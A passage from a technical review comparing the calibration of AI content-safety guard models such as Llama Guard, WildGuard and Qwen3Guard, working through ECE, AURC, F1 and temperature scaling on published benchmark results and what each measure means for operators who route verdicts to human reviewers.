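An operator who sends every verdict with confidence below 0.999 to a human reviewer would catch the first example mistake but miss the second. Temperature scaling might help. With $T = 3$, the second mistake's logit difference falls from 13.8 to 4.6 and its confidence from 0.999999 to 0.99. Lek and colleagues did not fit temperatures for the baselines, so it isn't clear how much this would lower Llama Guard 4's NLL.

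### Mistakes above 90 percent confidence

Lek and colleagues also measured what they call the overconfident error rate, the share of all items that a guard gets wrong with confidence above 90 percent. The imaginary guard in the first section, which made 10 mistakes at confidence 0.98 in 100 verdicts, has a rate of 10 percent. If an operator acts automatically on every verdict above 90 percent confidence, this rate is the share of traffic that the guard gets wrong and nobody reviews.

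The name is slightly misleading, because a perfectly calibrated guard can have a rate above zero. If all its verdicts had confidence 0.95, it would be wrong 5 percent of the time, and every mistake would count. The rate therefore depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A mistake at confidence 0.91 also counts the same as one at 0.999999, so the rate can't show the kind of extreme mistake that would explain Llama Guard 4's NLL.

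Lek and colleagues report the overconfident error rate only in a figure that plots it against ECE. LLaDA-Guard is low on both. The released guards with the best classification results have a higher ECE, a higher overconfident error rate, or both, and for Qwen3Guard both are substantially higher. Exact values are hard to read from the figure, and those of the most extreme guards can't be read at all because the figure moves outliers inward to fit.

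### The ranking without PHTest

PHTest contains only safe prompts, so it has the same problem as the all-unsafe sets in Liu and colleagues' audit, with the classes swapped. ECE on this set mostly duplicates the false-alarm rate, and the two are within four points of each other for eight of the ten guards in the next table.

The last two columns give the published average and an average that leaves out PHTest. The second average is calculated from the ECE that Lek and colleagues report for each set. All figures are percentages.

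| Guard | PHTest: false alarms | PHTest: ECE | ECE, all seven sets | ECE, six mixed sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 12.1 | 15.1 | 8.8 | 7.7 |
| WildGuard 7B | 23.0 | 23.8 | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 26.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 8.9 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 19.7 | 30.5 | 12.6 | 9.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5.2 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 23.8 | 26.3 | 14.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 19.8 | 23.5 | 13.8 | 12.2 |
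| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 31.9 | 34.4 | 16.6 | 13.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 12.7 | 13.7 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 72.1 | 65.4 | 25.8 | 19.2 |

Without PHTest, WildGuard, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and NemoGuard all overtake Llama Guard 3, and Llama Guard 4 falls from the middle of the table to second from last. Both Llama Guards ranked higher with PHTest included because they rarely flag harmless prompts. That advantage matters to operators whose users often ask harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill mosquitoes, but the false-alarm rate already measures it directly.

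LLaDA-Guard stays in first place, about one point ahead of WildGuard. The five best guards are within 2.1 points of one another, so their order could easily change on another sample of test sets. Lek and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

The averages also hide how much the results depend on the test set. Including ShieldGemma, a different guard has the lowest ECE on each of the seven sets. WildGuard is best on XSTest, NemoGuard on SafeRLHF and Qwen3Guard 0.6B on BeaverTails. LLaDA-Guard is best only on XSTest-Response, at 1.9 percent. It has the lowest average because its ECE is at most 16.0 percent, on OpenAI Moderation, while every released guard exceeds 20 percent on at least one set.

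### Qwen3Guard's third label

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the policy in force. To compare Qwen3Guard with two-label guards, a tester has to count "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

Lek and colleagues used only strict mode, which they describe as the best-performing one, but loose mode has a higher F1 on two of their prompt sets. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the 8B model's F1 on OpenAI Moderation as 68.8 percent in strict mode and 81.3 percent in loose mode, and on ToxicChat as 68.9 and 82.8 percent. The Qwen team attribute this to the more permissive labels of these two sets.

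The mode probably affects calibration too, since strict mode turns borderline items into "unsafe" verdicts that these sets count as wrong. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured the 0.6B model's ECE at 4.5 percent on OpenAI Moderation and 6.3 percent on ToxicChat, while Lek and colleagues found 28.8 and 15.5 percent. Pham and colleagues' F1 scores, 78.8 and 74.7 percent, are much closer to the Qwen team's loose-mode figures than to the strict ones. But the mode can't explain all of the difference in ECE, because it barely changes F1 on BeaverTails, where the two ECE measurements are still 2.1 and 10.5 percent.

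Pham and colleagues focused more on inputs that guards don't normally see, such as logs of AI agents using tools, or conversations to be judged against a policy supplied with the input. Every released guard they measured had an ECE above 30 percent on at least one of three such test sets. Llama Guard 3's was between 32 and 41 percent on all three. Like Lek and colleagues, they were comparing the guards with one of their own, which they had trained to be well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of input.

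### How LLaDA-Guard gets its probability

LLaDA-Guard compares how probable the message is under each of the two labels, whereas all the other guards in the benchmark read the message and predict a verdict token. Lek and colleagues built it on LLaDA, a masked diffusion language model. Such a model learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides, instead of writing from left to right.

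To classify a prompt, LLaDA-Guard takes the label "unsafe" as given, hides about 15 percent of the prompt's tokens, and computes how probable the real tokens are in the hidden places. It does this for three random choices of tokens and averages the results. Then it repeats the procedure with the label "safe". For response classification it hides only parts of the response, and the user's prompt stays visible. With $x$ for the text being classified, the score and the unsafe probability are

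$$s = \log p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid \text{safe}), \qquad p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

A score of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. The conversion assumes that safe and unsafe items are equally common, as they were in LLaDA-Guard's 40,000 training examples.

Lek and colleagues argue that this design makes the guard account for the whole message, while a guard that only has to get one token right can learn to react to a few suspicious words. This could plausibly explain better calibration, but their experiments don't isolate this effect. They did compare scoring the text with having the same trained weights predict a verdict token directly. Scoring the text did better on all five test sets, by an average of 4.1 points of F1 and 2.8 points of AUPRC. They report no ECE, Brier score or NLL for the direct mode, so the comparison doesn't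 show whether scoring the text improves calibration.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the direct mode, because Lek and colleagues trained the weights to score text, not to predict verdicts.

Other explanations are possible. LLaDA-Guard has a different base model from the others, and averaging over several random choices of hidden tokens may smooth out extreme scores. On the validation set of NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 dataset, ECE fell consistently when Lek and colleagues used several passes through the model instead of one. The extra passes require more computation, since LLaDA-Guard uses six per verdict by default and a normal guard uses one.

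Lek and colleagues chose the test sets and ran all the baselines themselves, so LLaDA-Guard's lead needs independent confirmation. This is less of a concern for comparisons among the released guards, since the team had no evident reason to favour one over another.

### Guards that reason before the verdict

Some recent guards write out a chain of reasoning before they give a verdict. Lek and colleagues' benchmark includes none of them, but Na (2026) examined one, GuardReasoner-VL, a 3B guard for text and images, in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* and found that 99.8 percent of its verdict-token probabilities were at zero or one.

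This is probably because the reasoning has settled the verdict before the guard reaches the verdict token. If the reasoning ends with the conclusion that a response is harmful, the word "harmful" is almost certain to follow. The token's probability then measures how predictable the word is after that reasoning and has little to do with the chance that the verdict is right.

Na's results suggest that sampling several chains and counting how often each verdict comes up would not be a good way to get a useful probability. Two chains for the same text led to different verdicts in only 2.5 percent of cases, while the guard's F1 on text was about 79 percent. The guard must therefore repeat most of its mistakes whatever chain it writes.

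With scores like these, an operator has almost no choice of threshold. When Na capped false alarms at one percent, the reasoning guard kept only about ten percent of its recall.

Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, passes the message through the model once without generating text, and a small classifier on top turns the result into a probability. Its ECE was 4.3 percent, or 1.5 percent after temperature scaling. Its error rate was 17.2 percent on all items, and 5.5 percent when it judged only the half it was most confident about.

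Na does not give an ECE for the reasoning guard, but by the argument used for Llama Guard 4 above, it should be close to the guard's error rate. The study covers only one reasoning guard, and Na built the competing guard, so the study is a reason for caution about reasoning guards but not yet a general result.

### What the makers measure

The developers' own reports contain little information about calibration. The Qwen team evaluates Qwen3Guard with F1 and gives precision and recall for a few datasets. Padhi and colleagues report more metrics for Granite Guardian, including AUPRC and recall at fixed false-positive rates of 10, 1 and 0.1 percent. These metrics measure only verdicts or ranking.

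The omission is odd in IBM's case, because Padhi and colleagues put work into how the probability is calculated. A guard that answers "Yes" or "No" may also give some probability to variants such as lowercase "yes". Granite Guardian's published method takes the 20 most probable tokens and adds up the probabilities of all the variants of each answer before comparing the totals. Suppose the guard gives 0.60 to "Yes", 0.10 to "yes" and 0.25 to "No". The unsafe probability is 0.60/0.85, or 0.71, from the two main tokens alone, and 0.70/0.95, or 0.74, with the variants included.

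Padhi and colleagues say that this improves the estimate of the guard's confidence, but they don't test whether the new probabilities match the success rates better. They also used these probabilities to build the guard. After a first round of training, they sent human annotators 1,000 messages on which its confidence was lowest, near 0.5. They advise operators to choose a probability threshold that suits their own use.

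The Qwen team handled borderline content by adding a third label, "controversial". In early experiments, they found that doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made the guard more permissive, moving some borderline items from "unsafe" to "safe". They then trained pairs of models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples and marked an item "controversial" when the models disagreed about it. This gives operators a separate category for doubtful cases, but it doesn't show how often the guard is right when it gives a particular probability.

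## Four guards against general-purpose models on the same items (Safety-Flag, 2026)

The two broad audits compared guards only with other guards. In July 2026, Yibo Hu of the Illinois Institute of Technology published *Safety-Flag*, which compares four guards with six general-purpose language models that anyone could prompt to do the same job. All the systems classify the same items, so differences between them can't come from the choice of items.

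### The items and the confidence scores

Hu drew 198 to 200 items, about half harmful and half benign, from each of seven public test sets. The guard comparison covers six of these sets, or about 1,200 items: BeaverTails, XSTest, WildGuard, Aegis, ToxiChat and ToxiGen. Hu left out the seventh, Ethics, which has descriptions of everyday actions labelled moral or immoral, because content-safety guards aren't meant to make moral judgments of this kind.

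The six sets include prompts, chatbots' answers and, in ToxiGen, statements about groups of people. The averages therefore mix prompt classification with response classification and include text that isn't part of a chatbot conversation.

Each guard ran through its own interface, and Hu took the guard's confidence from the two verdict tokens, as Liu and colleagues did. The general-purpose models answered a multiple-choice question in which (A) meant "flag" and (B) meant "do not flag", and Hu took their confidence from the two letters in the same way.

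ToxiChat is a different dataset from ToxicChat, which appears in both audits. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled 10,166 messages that real users sent to the Vicuna demo, of which 7.1 percent are toxic. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) built ToxiChat from 2,000 Reddit threads and added replies by the language models DialoGPT and GPT-3. Five crowd workers labelled each thread, and a comment counts as offensive if at least two of them marked it offensive. The definition includes rude remarks about individuals, which may not break a guard's policy. A guard's result on one set is therefore weak evidence of its result on the other.

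### Results for the guards

The table gives averages over the six sets. The first three columns are percentages.

| System | False alarms | Misses | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8 | 34.5 | 15.5 | 0.094 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1 | 10.9 | 9.2 | 0.069 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7 | 16.7 | 7.6 | 0.083 |
| General-purpose models (mean) | 32.9 | 18.2 | 20.5 | 0.140 |

The fourth guard, ShieldGemma 9B, missed half of the harmful items, largely because its policy covers only four kinds of harm. The name "Aegis 7B" could refer to either the Defensive or the Permissive version.

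All three guards in the table raise fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model and have a lower ECE. Llama Guard 3 has a low false-alarm rate but misses about a third of the harmful items, almost twice as many as the general-purpose models do on average.

WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlap with the test sets of the same name, but this can't explain most of their lead in calibration. Even if WildGuard's ECE on its own set were zero, its average on the other five would be 11.0 percent. The same calculation gives 9.1 percent for Aegis. Both are well below Llama Guard 3's 15.5 percent.

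Half of the items are harmful, compared with 7.1 percent of the messages in ToxicChat, so these figures do not apply directly to live traffic.

### The area under the risk-coverage curve

AURC measures how well a system's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed the area as a way to score confidence. To compute it, sort the verdicts from most to least confident, keep only the $k$ most confident, and work out the error rate among them. The share of verdicts kept is called the coverage, and the error rate among them is called the risk. AURC is the average risk over every possible $k$:

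$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{e_k}{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of verdicts and $e_k$ is the number of mistakes among the $k$ most confident. Suppose a guard gives five verdicts and one is wrong. If the wrong verdict is the least confident, the risks are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1/5, and AURC is 0.04. If it is the most confident, the risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, and AURC is 0.46. A random order would give 0.20 on average, which is the guard's overall error rate.

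An operator who sends the least confident verdicts to human reviewers needs a model with a low AURC. For the general-purpose models, *Safety-Flag* reports the error rate on the more confident half of the verdicts, which would stay automated. Sending the other half to reviewers lowers the error rate of the automated verdicts from 17.3 to 8.4 percent for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32.2 to 24.7 percent for OLMo-2-7B.

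AURC can disagree with ECE because AURC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, while ECE depends on their values. Temperature scaling changes the values but not the order. When Hu fitted a temperature of 5.7 to the general-purpose model Mistral-7B, its ECE fell from 19.8 to 3.5 percent, but its AURC stayed at 0.137 and reviewers would have received the same items.

Conversely, the guard in the first section that outputs 0.5 for everything has an ECE of zero, but its AURC is the same as for a random order because its confidence doesn't help in choosing which verdicts to review.

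### Aegis against WildGuard

Aegis has the lowest ECE in the table and WildGuard the lowest AURC. Their ECEs differ by 1.6 points, which is too little to rank them. Hu's guard table has no confidence intervals, but those for the general-purpose models, computed on about 1,400 items, are roughly four to five points wide.

Chance also inflates the guards' ECE figures, because each is an average of six measurements on about 200 items. With Hu's ten bins, a perfectly calibrated guard would still have a measured ECE of about 3 percent on 200 items if it gave three quarters of its verdicts a confidence near 0.97 and spread the rest evenly over the lower bins.

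WildGuard's advantage in AURC comes mostly from making fewer mistakes. Because the sets are balanced, a guard's error rate is the average of its false-alarm and miss rates, which is 12.0 percent for WildGuard and 17.7 percent for Aegis. That is a difference of roughly 70 mistakes in 1,200 items. Geifman and colleagues give a formula for the lowest AURC that a classifier with error rate $r$ can reach, which it does when all its mistakes have lower confidence than all its right verdicts:

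$$\text{AURC}_{\min} \approx r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

This is about 0.008 for WildGuard and 0.017 for Aegis, so the difference in error rates alone accounts for about two thirds of the 0.014 gap between them. Aegis does better relative to a random order, because its AURC is less than half of its error rate, while WildGuard's is more than half. Aegis's confidence may therefore be the better guide to its own mistakes, but WildGuard makes fewer mistakes.

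The remaining gap could also depend on a handful of items. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC gives too much weight to mistakes made with high confidence. A very confident mistake counts in the risk at every coverage level, and it counts most when few verdicts are kept. In a set of 200 items, the most confident mistake adds about eight times as much to AURC as a mistake of middling confidence. One such mistake raises a guard's average over the six sets by about 0.005, so three of them in different sets would cancel WildGuard's lead, and three disputed labels could be enough to produce them.

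Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of mistakes by the number of all items instead of the number of items kept. The most confident mistake then counts only twice as much as one in the middle of the confidence ranking. This substantially changed the ranking of confidence measures on five of the six datasets in their benchmark. Hu published every verdict and confidence score, so anyone can recompute the comparison between Aegis and WildGuard this way.

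WildGuard still looks like a better choice than Aegis for an operator who plans to use human reviewers, since the difference in error rates is much larger than chance would explain. Aegis's small lead in ECE matters less, because an operator with some labelled data may be able to lower WildGuard's ECE by rescaling but can't remove either model's mistakes that way.

### How much better guards are than general-purpose models

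The general-purpose models differ widely around their mean, so the next table gives each model's results. False alarms, misses and ECE are averages over the guards' six sets, calculated from the published figures for each set and rounded to whole percentages. AURC is the published average over all seven sets, including Ethics.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20 | 9 | 14 | 0.047 |
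| Gemma-2-9B | 28 | 8 | 17 | 0.080 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 50 | 17 | 0.195 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 23 | 19 | 0.103 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 11 | 20 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82 | 9 | 35 | 0.290 |

Llama-3.1-8B raises the general-purpose models' average ECE from 17 to 20.5 percent. Llama Guard 3's ECE of 15.5 percent is only slightly lower than the average without it. Qwen2.5-32B has a lower ECE than Llama Guard 3 and a lower AURC than any of the guards, but it is also much larger than they are. Hu treats its results as only indicative because part of the run used a compressed version of the model. WildGuard and Aegis have a lower ECE than all six general-purpose models.

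The general-purpose models' results also depend on the wording of the question. When Hu swapped the letters so that (A) meant "do not flag", Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97 to 33 percent. Much of its apparent tendency to flag must have been a bias toward the first option. Guard models come with a fixed instruction, so users are less likely to cause this problem by accident.

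The guards' lower ECE is mainly an advantage for operators who use the probabilities without recalibrating them. All six general-purpose models are overconfident, with an average confidence of 94 percent and an average accuracy of 74 percent. A single temperature easily reduces this kind of error. Hu's fitted temperatures range from 2.7 to 9.0. On held-out items, they lowered the ECE of five of the six models to between 3.5 and 5.1 percent, and that of the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, from 36.8 to 11.8 percent.

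Those five results are lower than Aegis's 7.6 percent, though the figures aren't strictly comparable. For the rescaled results, Hu pooled the items of all seven sets before binning, which reduces the inflation from small samples and allows errors on different sets to cancel. Hu also fitted each temperature on a random half of the same pool, so the fitting and test data had the same mix. Liu and colleagues had less success with guards when they fitted a temperature on XSTest and used it on other sets, and an operator whose traffic differs from the fitting data could also have less success.

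### Calibration error split by true label

*Safety-Flag* also computes class-conditional ECE, which is ECE measured separately on truly harmful and truly benign items. The difference between the two is clearest for Llama-3.1-8B, which flags nearly everything and has an ECE of 3.0 percent on harmful items and 73.0 percent on benign ones. Its pooled ECE of 36.8 percent is about halfway between these values and does not show the difference.

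Each half of the data contains only one class, so it has the same problem as the all-unsafe sets in Liu and colleagues' audit. The split is therefore more useful for showing which kind of mistake a system makes than for measuring its calibration.

OLMo-2-7B has the opposite problem to Llama-3.1-8B, and its pooled ECE is more misleading. Its ECE is 31.0 percent on harmful items and 6.3 percent on benign ones, an average of 18.7, but its pooled ECE is 12.7 percent. With equal numbers of harmful and benign items, pooled ECE is at most the average of the two classes' ECEs, and it is lower when overconfidence on one class cancels underconfidence on the other within the same bin. OLMo-2-7B has the lowest pooled ECE of the five models in Hu's main ranking, but it misses more harmful items than the other four.

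Hu's guard table doesn't report ECE separately for harmful and benign items. Like OLMo-2-7B, Llama Guard 3 has few false alarms and many misses, so its ECE is probably higher on harmful items than on benign ones, and its errors may partly cancel out in its average of 15.5 percent. The split can be calculated without running the guards again, because the release includes every item's label and each guard's verdict and confidence.

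## High F1 with poor calibration, and the reverse

A guard can get most of its verdicts right and still attach misleading probabilities to them. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with WildGuard, which has an F1 of 92.8 percent and an ECE of 34.9 percent on HarmBench's adversarial prompts. The example is less clear than it looks, because an F1 that high limits how overconfident a guard can be.

### Why F1 does not depend on confidence

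F1 depends only on the verdicts, so unsafe probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 affect it equally. The imaginary guard in the first section was right on 82 of 100 items and had an F1 of 81 percent. The table shows what would happen if it gave the same 100 verdicts, all with the same confidence.

| Confidence of every verdict | F1 (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 81 | 27 |
| 0.82 | 81 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 81 | 18 |

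Real guards can also become better calibrated with no change in F1. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each of the three Llama Guards on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data. On the WildGuardMix test prompts, ECE fell from 28.6 to 19.9 percent for Llama Guard 1, from 26.8 to 19.9 percent for Llama Guard 2 and from 20.5 to 16.4 percent for Llama Guard 3. F1 stayed the same for all three because temperature scaling never changes a verdict.

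### How F1 limits overconfidence

F1 does limit the number of mistakes, and the number of mistakes limits overconfidence. Write TP for the unsafe items that a guard flags, FP for its false alarms and FN for its misses. An F1 of $f$ means

$$f = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{FP} + \text{FN} = \frac{2(1-f)}{f}\,\text{TP}$$

The test set contains at least TP + FP + FN items, plus any safe items that the guard passed. Its error rate $r$ is therefore

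$$r \le \frac{\text{FP}+\text{FN}}{\text{TP}+\text{FP}+\text{FN}} = \frac{2(1-f)}{2-f}$$

The error rate reaches this limit when the guard correctly passes no safe items, for instance because the set has none. For an F1 of 92.8 percent, the limit is 13.4 percent.

As in the earlier check on the Llama Guards, overconfident bins can add no more to ECE than the error rate. They account for at most 13.4 of WildGuard's 34.9 points of ECE, so at least 21.5 points come from underconfident bins.

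That would be a lot of underconfidence. Confidence never falls below 50 percent, so the gap in an underconfident bin is at most 50 points, and at least 43 percent of the verdicts would have to be in such bins. WildGuard's average confidence on the set could be at most 78.5 percent, while on the ordinary WildGuardMix prompts most of its verdicts have confidence above 90 percent.

### Whether the two figures describe the same verdicts

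The other possibility is that the F1 and the ECE come from different verdicts or labels. Liu and colleagues report both scores in a figure that shows only one bar for each. Their appendix has reliability diagrams for the plain HarmBench prompts but none for the adversarial ones. It does report how three recalibration methods changed the ECE on the adversarial set, and two of these results are hard to reconcile with an F1 of 92.8 percent.

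Temperature scaling with a temperature fitted on XSTest raised WildGuard's ECE from 4.4 to 5.7 percent on SimpleSafetyTests and from 6.3 to 8.2 percent on the plain HarmBench prompts. The temperature was probably above 1, because WildGuard's verdicts on these two sets seem to be nearly all correct, so lowering its confidence could only make its calibration worse. If close to half of its verdicts on the adversarial prompts were underconfident too, the same temperature should have raised the ECE there, but the ECE fell slightly, from 34.9 to 34.3 percent.

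The other is contextual calibration, which multiplies WildGuard's odds of "unsafe" by about 199. If every prompt in the adversarial set counts as unsafe, as one would expect from a set of jailbreak attempts, an F1 of 92.8 percent means that WildGuard flags 86.6 percent of them. After the correction, each flagged prompt has an unsafe probability of at least 0.995 and adds almost nothing to ECE. The 13.4 percent that it missed can add at most 13.4 points, so the corrected ECE should be below 14 percent, but Liu and colleagues report 26.2 percent.

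Liu and colleagues don't give the class split for this set, so some of the prompts may be labeled safe. If WildGuard correctly passed at least 14 percent of the set as safe, the 26.2 percent would be possible. But each safe prompt it passes correctly also lowers its maximum possible error rate, so the original 34.9 percent would require even more underconfidence.

The ECE figures would fit a guard that misses about a third of the attacks and is almost certain each time that the attack is safe. Such a guard would have an F1 of about 80 percent, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the F1 and the ECE describe different verdicts. For example, the F1 might come from text that the guard wrote and the ECE from logits read at a single position. The same mismatch could explain why the Llama Guards' ECE was often higher than their error rates in the same audit. Liu and colleagues have released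 their code, and a rerun that saved every label and probability would settle the question.

If WildGuard is underconfident on jailbreak prompts, it stops most of them but sends human reviewers many correct verdicts to check. If it labels a third of them safe with near certainty, those attacks reach the chatbot without review. Lek and colleagues cite the audit as evidence that guards are overconfident under jailbreaks, but WildGuard is mainly overconfident on these prompts only if the published F1 is too high.

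### Perfect verdicts given with too little confidence

The Llama-based HarmBench classifier has an F1 of 100 percent and an ECE of 6.4 percent on 62 answers that the chatbot Qwen gave to adversarial prompts. Because it made no mistakes, its accuracy is 100 percent in every bin, and its ECE is the difference between its average confidence and 100 percent. Its average confidence must therefore have been 93.6 percent, and the whole error is underconfidence. The Mistral-based HarmBench classifier also has an F1 of 100 percent on these answers, with an ECE of 3.0 percent.

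With only 62 answers, some of this could be luck. A perfectly calibrated guard with an average confidence of 97 percent would get all 62 right up to 15 percent of the time, so the Mistral-based classifier's result is compatible with perfect calibration. At an average confidence of 93.6 percent, the chance is below 2 percent. But these two are the only perfect scores among the audit's 90 combinations of guard and chatbot, and with that many combinations, some guard was likely to get lucky.

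Temperature scaling worsened both classifiers' calibration on Qwen's answers, which is consistent with underconfidence. ECE rose from 6.4 to 7.6 percent for the Llama-based classifier and from 3.0 to 5.6 percent for the Mistral-based one.

The limit on the error rate can reveal underconfidence in the other combinations. In 27 of the 90, the ECE is too high for overconfidence alone to explain, given the F1. For example, WildGuard's F1 on answers by the chatbot Zephyr is 94.5 percent, which limits overconfidence to 10.4 points, but its ECE is 21.3 percent. Chance probably explains part of the excess, because each chatbot contributed only between 33 and 69 answers. If a bin contains a single correct verdict with confidence 0.6, that bin shows 40 points of underconfidence. The doubt about whether F1 and ECE come from the same verdicts applies here too.

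### Low calibration error with a poor F1

In Lek and colleagues' benchmark, ShieldGemma 27B has an ECE of 4.2 percent on ToxicChat, lower than almost all the other guards, but its F1 there is 30.2 percent. The table compares this result with two other datasets on which its F1 is about the same. The unsafe shares are from Liu and colleagues' versions of the datasets, and the other columns are percentages from Lek and colleagues.

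| Test set | Unsafe share | AUPRC | F1 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 13% | 63.7 | 30.2 | 4.2 |
| SafeRLHF | 50% | 82.1 | 28.2 | 29.4 |
| BeaverTails | 55% | 79.1 | 28.5 | 35.5 |

The difference in ECE comes mostly from how common unsafe items are in each dataset. In ToxicChat, only 13 percent of messages are unsafe. If ShieldGemma 27B raised no false alarms, its F1 scores mean that it caught 18 percent of the unsafe items on ToxicChat and 17 percent on BeaverTails. The items it missed would make up 10 percent of ToxicChat but 46 percent of BeaverTails. High confidence in "safe" verdicts is therefore nearly justified on ToxicChat and badly wrong on BeaverTails, although the guard misses about the same share of unsafe items on both.

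A guard that gave every ToxicChat message an unsafe probability of 12.7 percent, the exact share of toxic messages, would have an ECE of zero and an F1 of zero.

ShieldGemma 27B is much better than that. Its AUPRC on ToxicChat is 63.7 percent, while random scores would get about 13 percent. It even does better than Llama Guard 3 there on two of the three measures:

| Guard on ToxicChat | AUPRC (%) | F1 (%) | ECE (%) |
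|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 63.7 | 30.2 | 4.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 57.9 | 54.0 | 7.7 |

ShieldGemma 27B orders the messages better and has the lower calibration error, but few of its scores are above 0.5. This is to be expected when unsafe messages are rare and the guard is often unsure. Suppose the test set has $P$ unsafe items and the guard has flagged $F$ items, so that F1 is $2\,\text{TP}/(F+P)$. If it flags one more item, whose probability of being unsafe is $p$, the expected F1 becomes

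$$\frac{2(\text{TP}+p)}{F+1+P}$$

This is higher than the current F1 exactly when $p$ is greater than $\text{TP}/(F+P)$, which is half the current F1. For a calibrated guard with an F1 of 30.2 percent, flagging any message with an unsafe probability above about 0.15 would raise F1. A calibrated guard's best F1 threshold is therefore never above 0.5, and it can be far below when harmful messages are hard to identify. ShieldGemma 27B isn't perfectly calibrated, so its best threshold may differ, but its low F1 reflects the 0.5 threshold more than the best F1 its scores could reach.

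When few answers are harmful, ECE can also be uninformative for every guard. Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on GPT-4's answers to the adversarial prompts, and all nine had an ECE of 0.0 percent. They explain that the attacks had mostly failed and that GPT-4's clear refusals were easy to classify. This result doesn't show how well calibrated the guards are on harmful answers.

### The best ranking with middling calibration

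Qwen3Guard 8B ranks unsafe items best in Lek and colleagues' benchmark, with an average AUPRC of 94.1 percent, but six of the other released guards have a lower average ECE than its 13.8 percent. The AUPRC average excludes PHTest, because AUPRC can't be computed on a set with no unsafe items. When PHTest is also excluded from the ECE average, all of the six except Llama Guard 4 still have a lower ECE than Qwen3Guard 8B.

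On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard 8B ranks messages better than NemoGuard but is less well calibrated. Its AUPRC is 89.8 percent against NemoGuard's 82.0 percent, but its F1 is lower (68.9 against 76.8 percent) and its ECE is higher (12.0 against 4.9 percent). Qwen3Guard seems to score too many harmless messages above 0.5, probably partly because Lek and colleagues used strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe. An operator with labelled messages could raise the threshold and keep the good ranking.

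These cases are exceptions, since guards with higher F1 tend, loosely, to be better calibrated. Across the twelve released guards in the benchmark, the rank correlation between average F1 and low average ECE is 0.78, calculated from the published figures without PHTest. For AUPRC and low ECE it is 0.59. Some correlation is expected, because mistakes lower F1 and also leave more room for overconfidence. Without the three guards with the lowest F1, however, the correlation between F1 and low ECE falls to 0.50, so F1 is a poor guide to calibration among guards that classify reasonably well.

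### Which decisions depend on which measure

An operator who blocks every message the guard labels "unsafe" and ignores the probability needs accurate verdicts at the threshold in use. F1 is a rough summary of that accuracy, but the false-alarm and miss rates are more useful because they show which kind of mistake the guard makes. Researchers who use a guard to count successful attacks also rely on its verdicts. Their total can still be right if misses and false alarms cancel out, but it will be too low if nearly all the mistakes are misses.

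Ranking matters when the operator can choose the cut-off. A team with time to review 200 messages a day needs the 200 most dangerous ones ranked first, and their exact probabilities don't matter. An operator with enough labelled traffic to find a good threshold by trial doesn't need accurate probabilities either. Qwen3Guard 8B would be a good choice for both, going by its AUPRC.

Calibration matters when the operator relies on the value of the probability itself, for example to set a threshold from the costs of mistakes. Suppose that passing a harmful message costs $c$ times as much as blocking a harmless one. Blocking a message with unsafe probability $p$ has an expected cost of $1-p$, and passing it has an expected cost of $cp$. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

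$$p > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

With $c = 9$, the threshold is 0.1. If 30 percent of the messages that a guard scores at 0.08 are harmful, this rule passes every message with that score when it should block them all. Calibration also matters for estimating the amount of harmful traffic by adding up probabilities, and for comparing the scores of two guards.

AURC is the measure for operators who send low-confidence verdicts to reviewers, because a count of mistakes doesn't show how confident the guard was in them. Lek and colleagues tested guards on NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to take control of a chatbot). Granite Guardian raised 20 false alarms, but its average confidence in them was between 61 and 71 percent, depending on how many suspicious words the prompts contained. Llama Guard 3 raised only one, with a confidence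 of 90.5 percent. WildGuard raised five, one of them with a confidence of 99.4 percent. If reviewers checked every verdict below 90 percent, they would probably see most of Granite Guardian's false alarms but miss Llama Guard 3's. There are too few false alarms to rank the guards, and Llama Guard 3 would still block fewer harmless prompts overall.

### What guard benchmarks report

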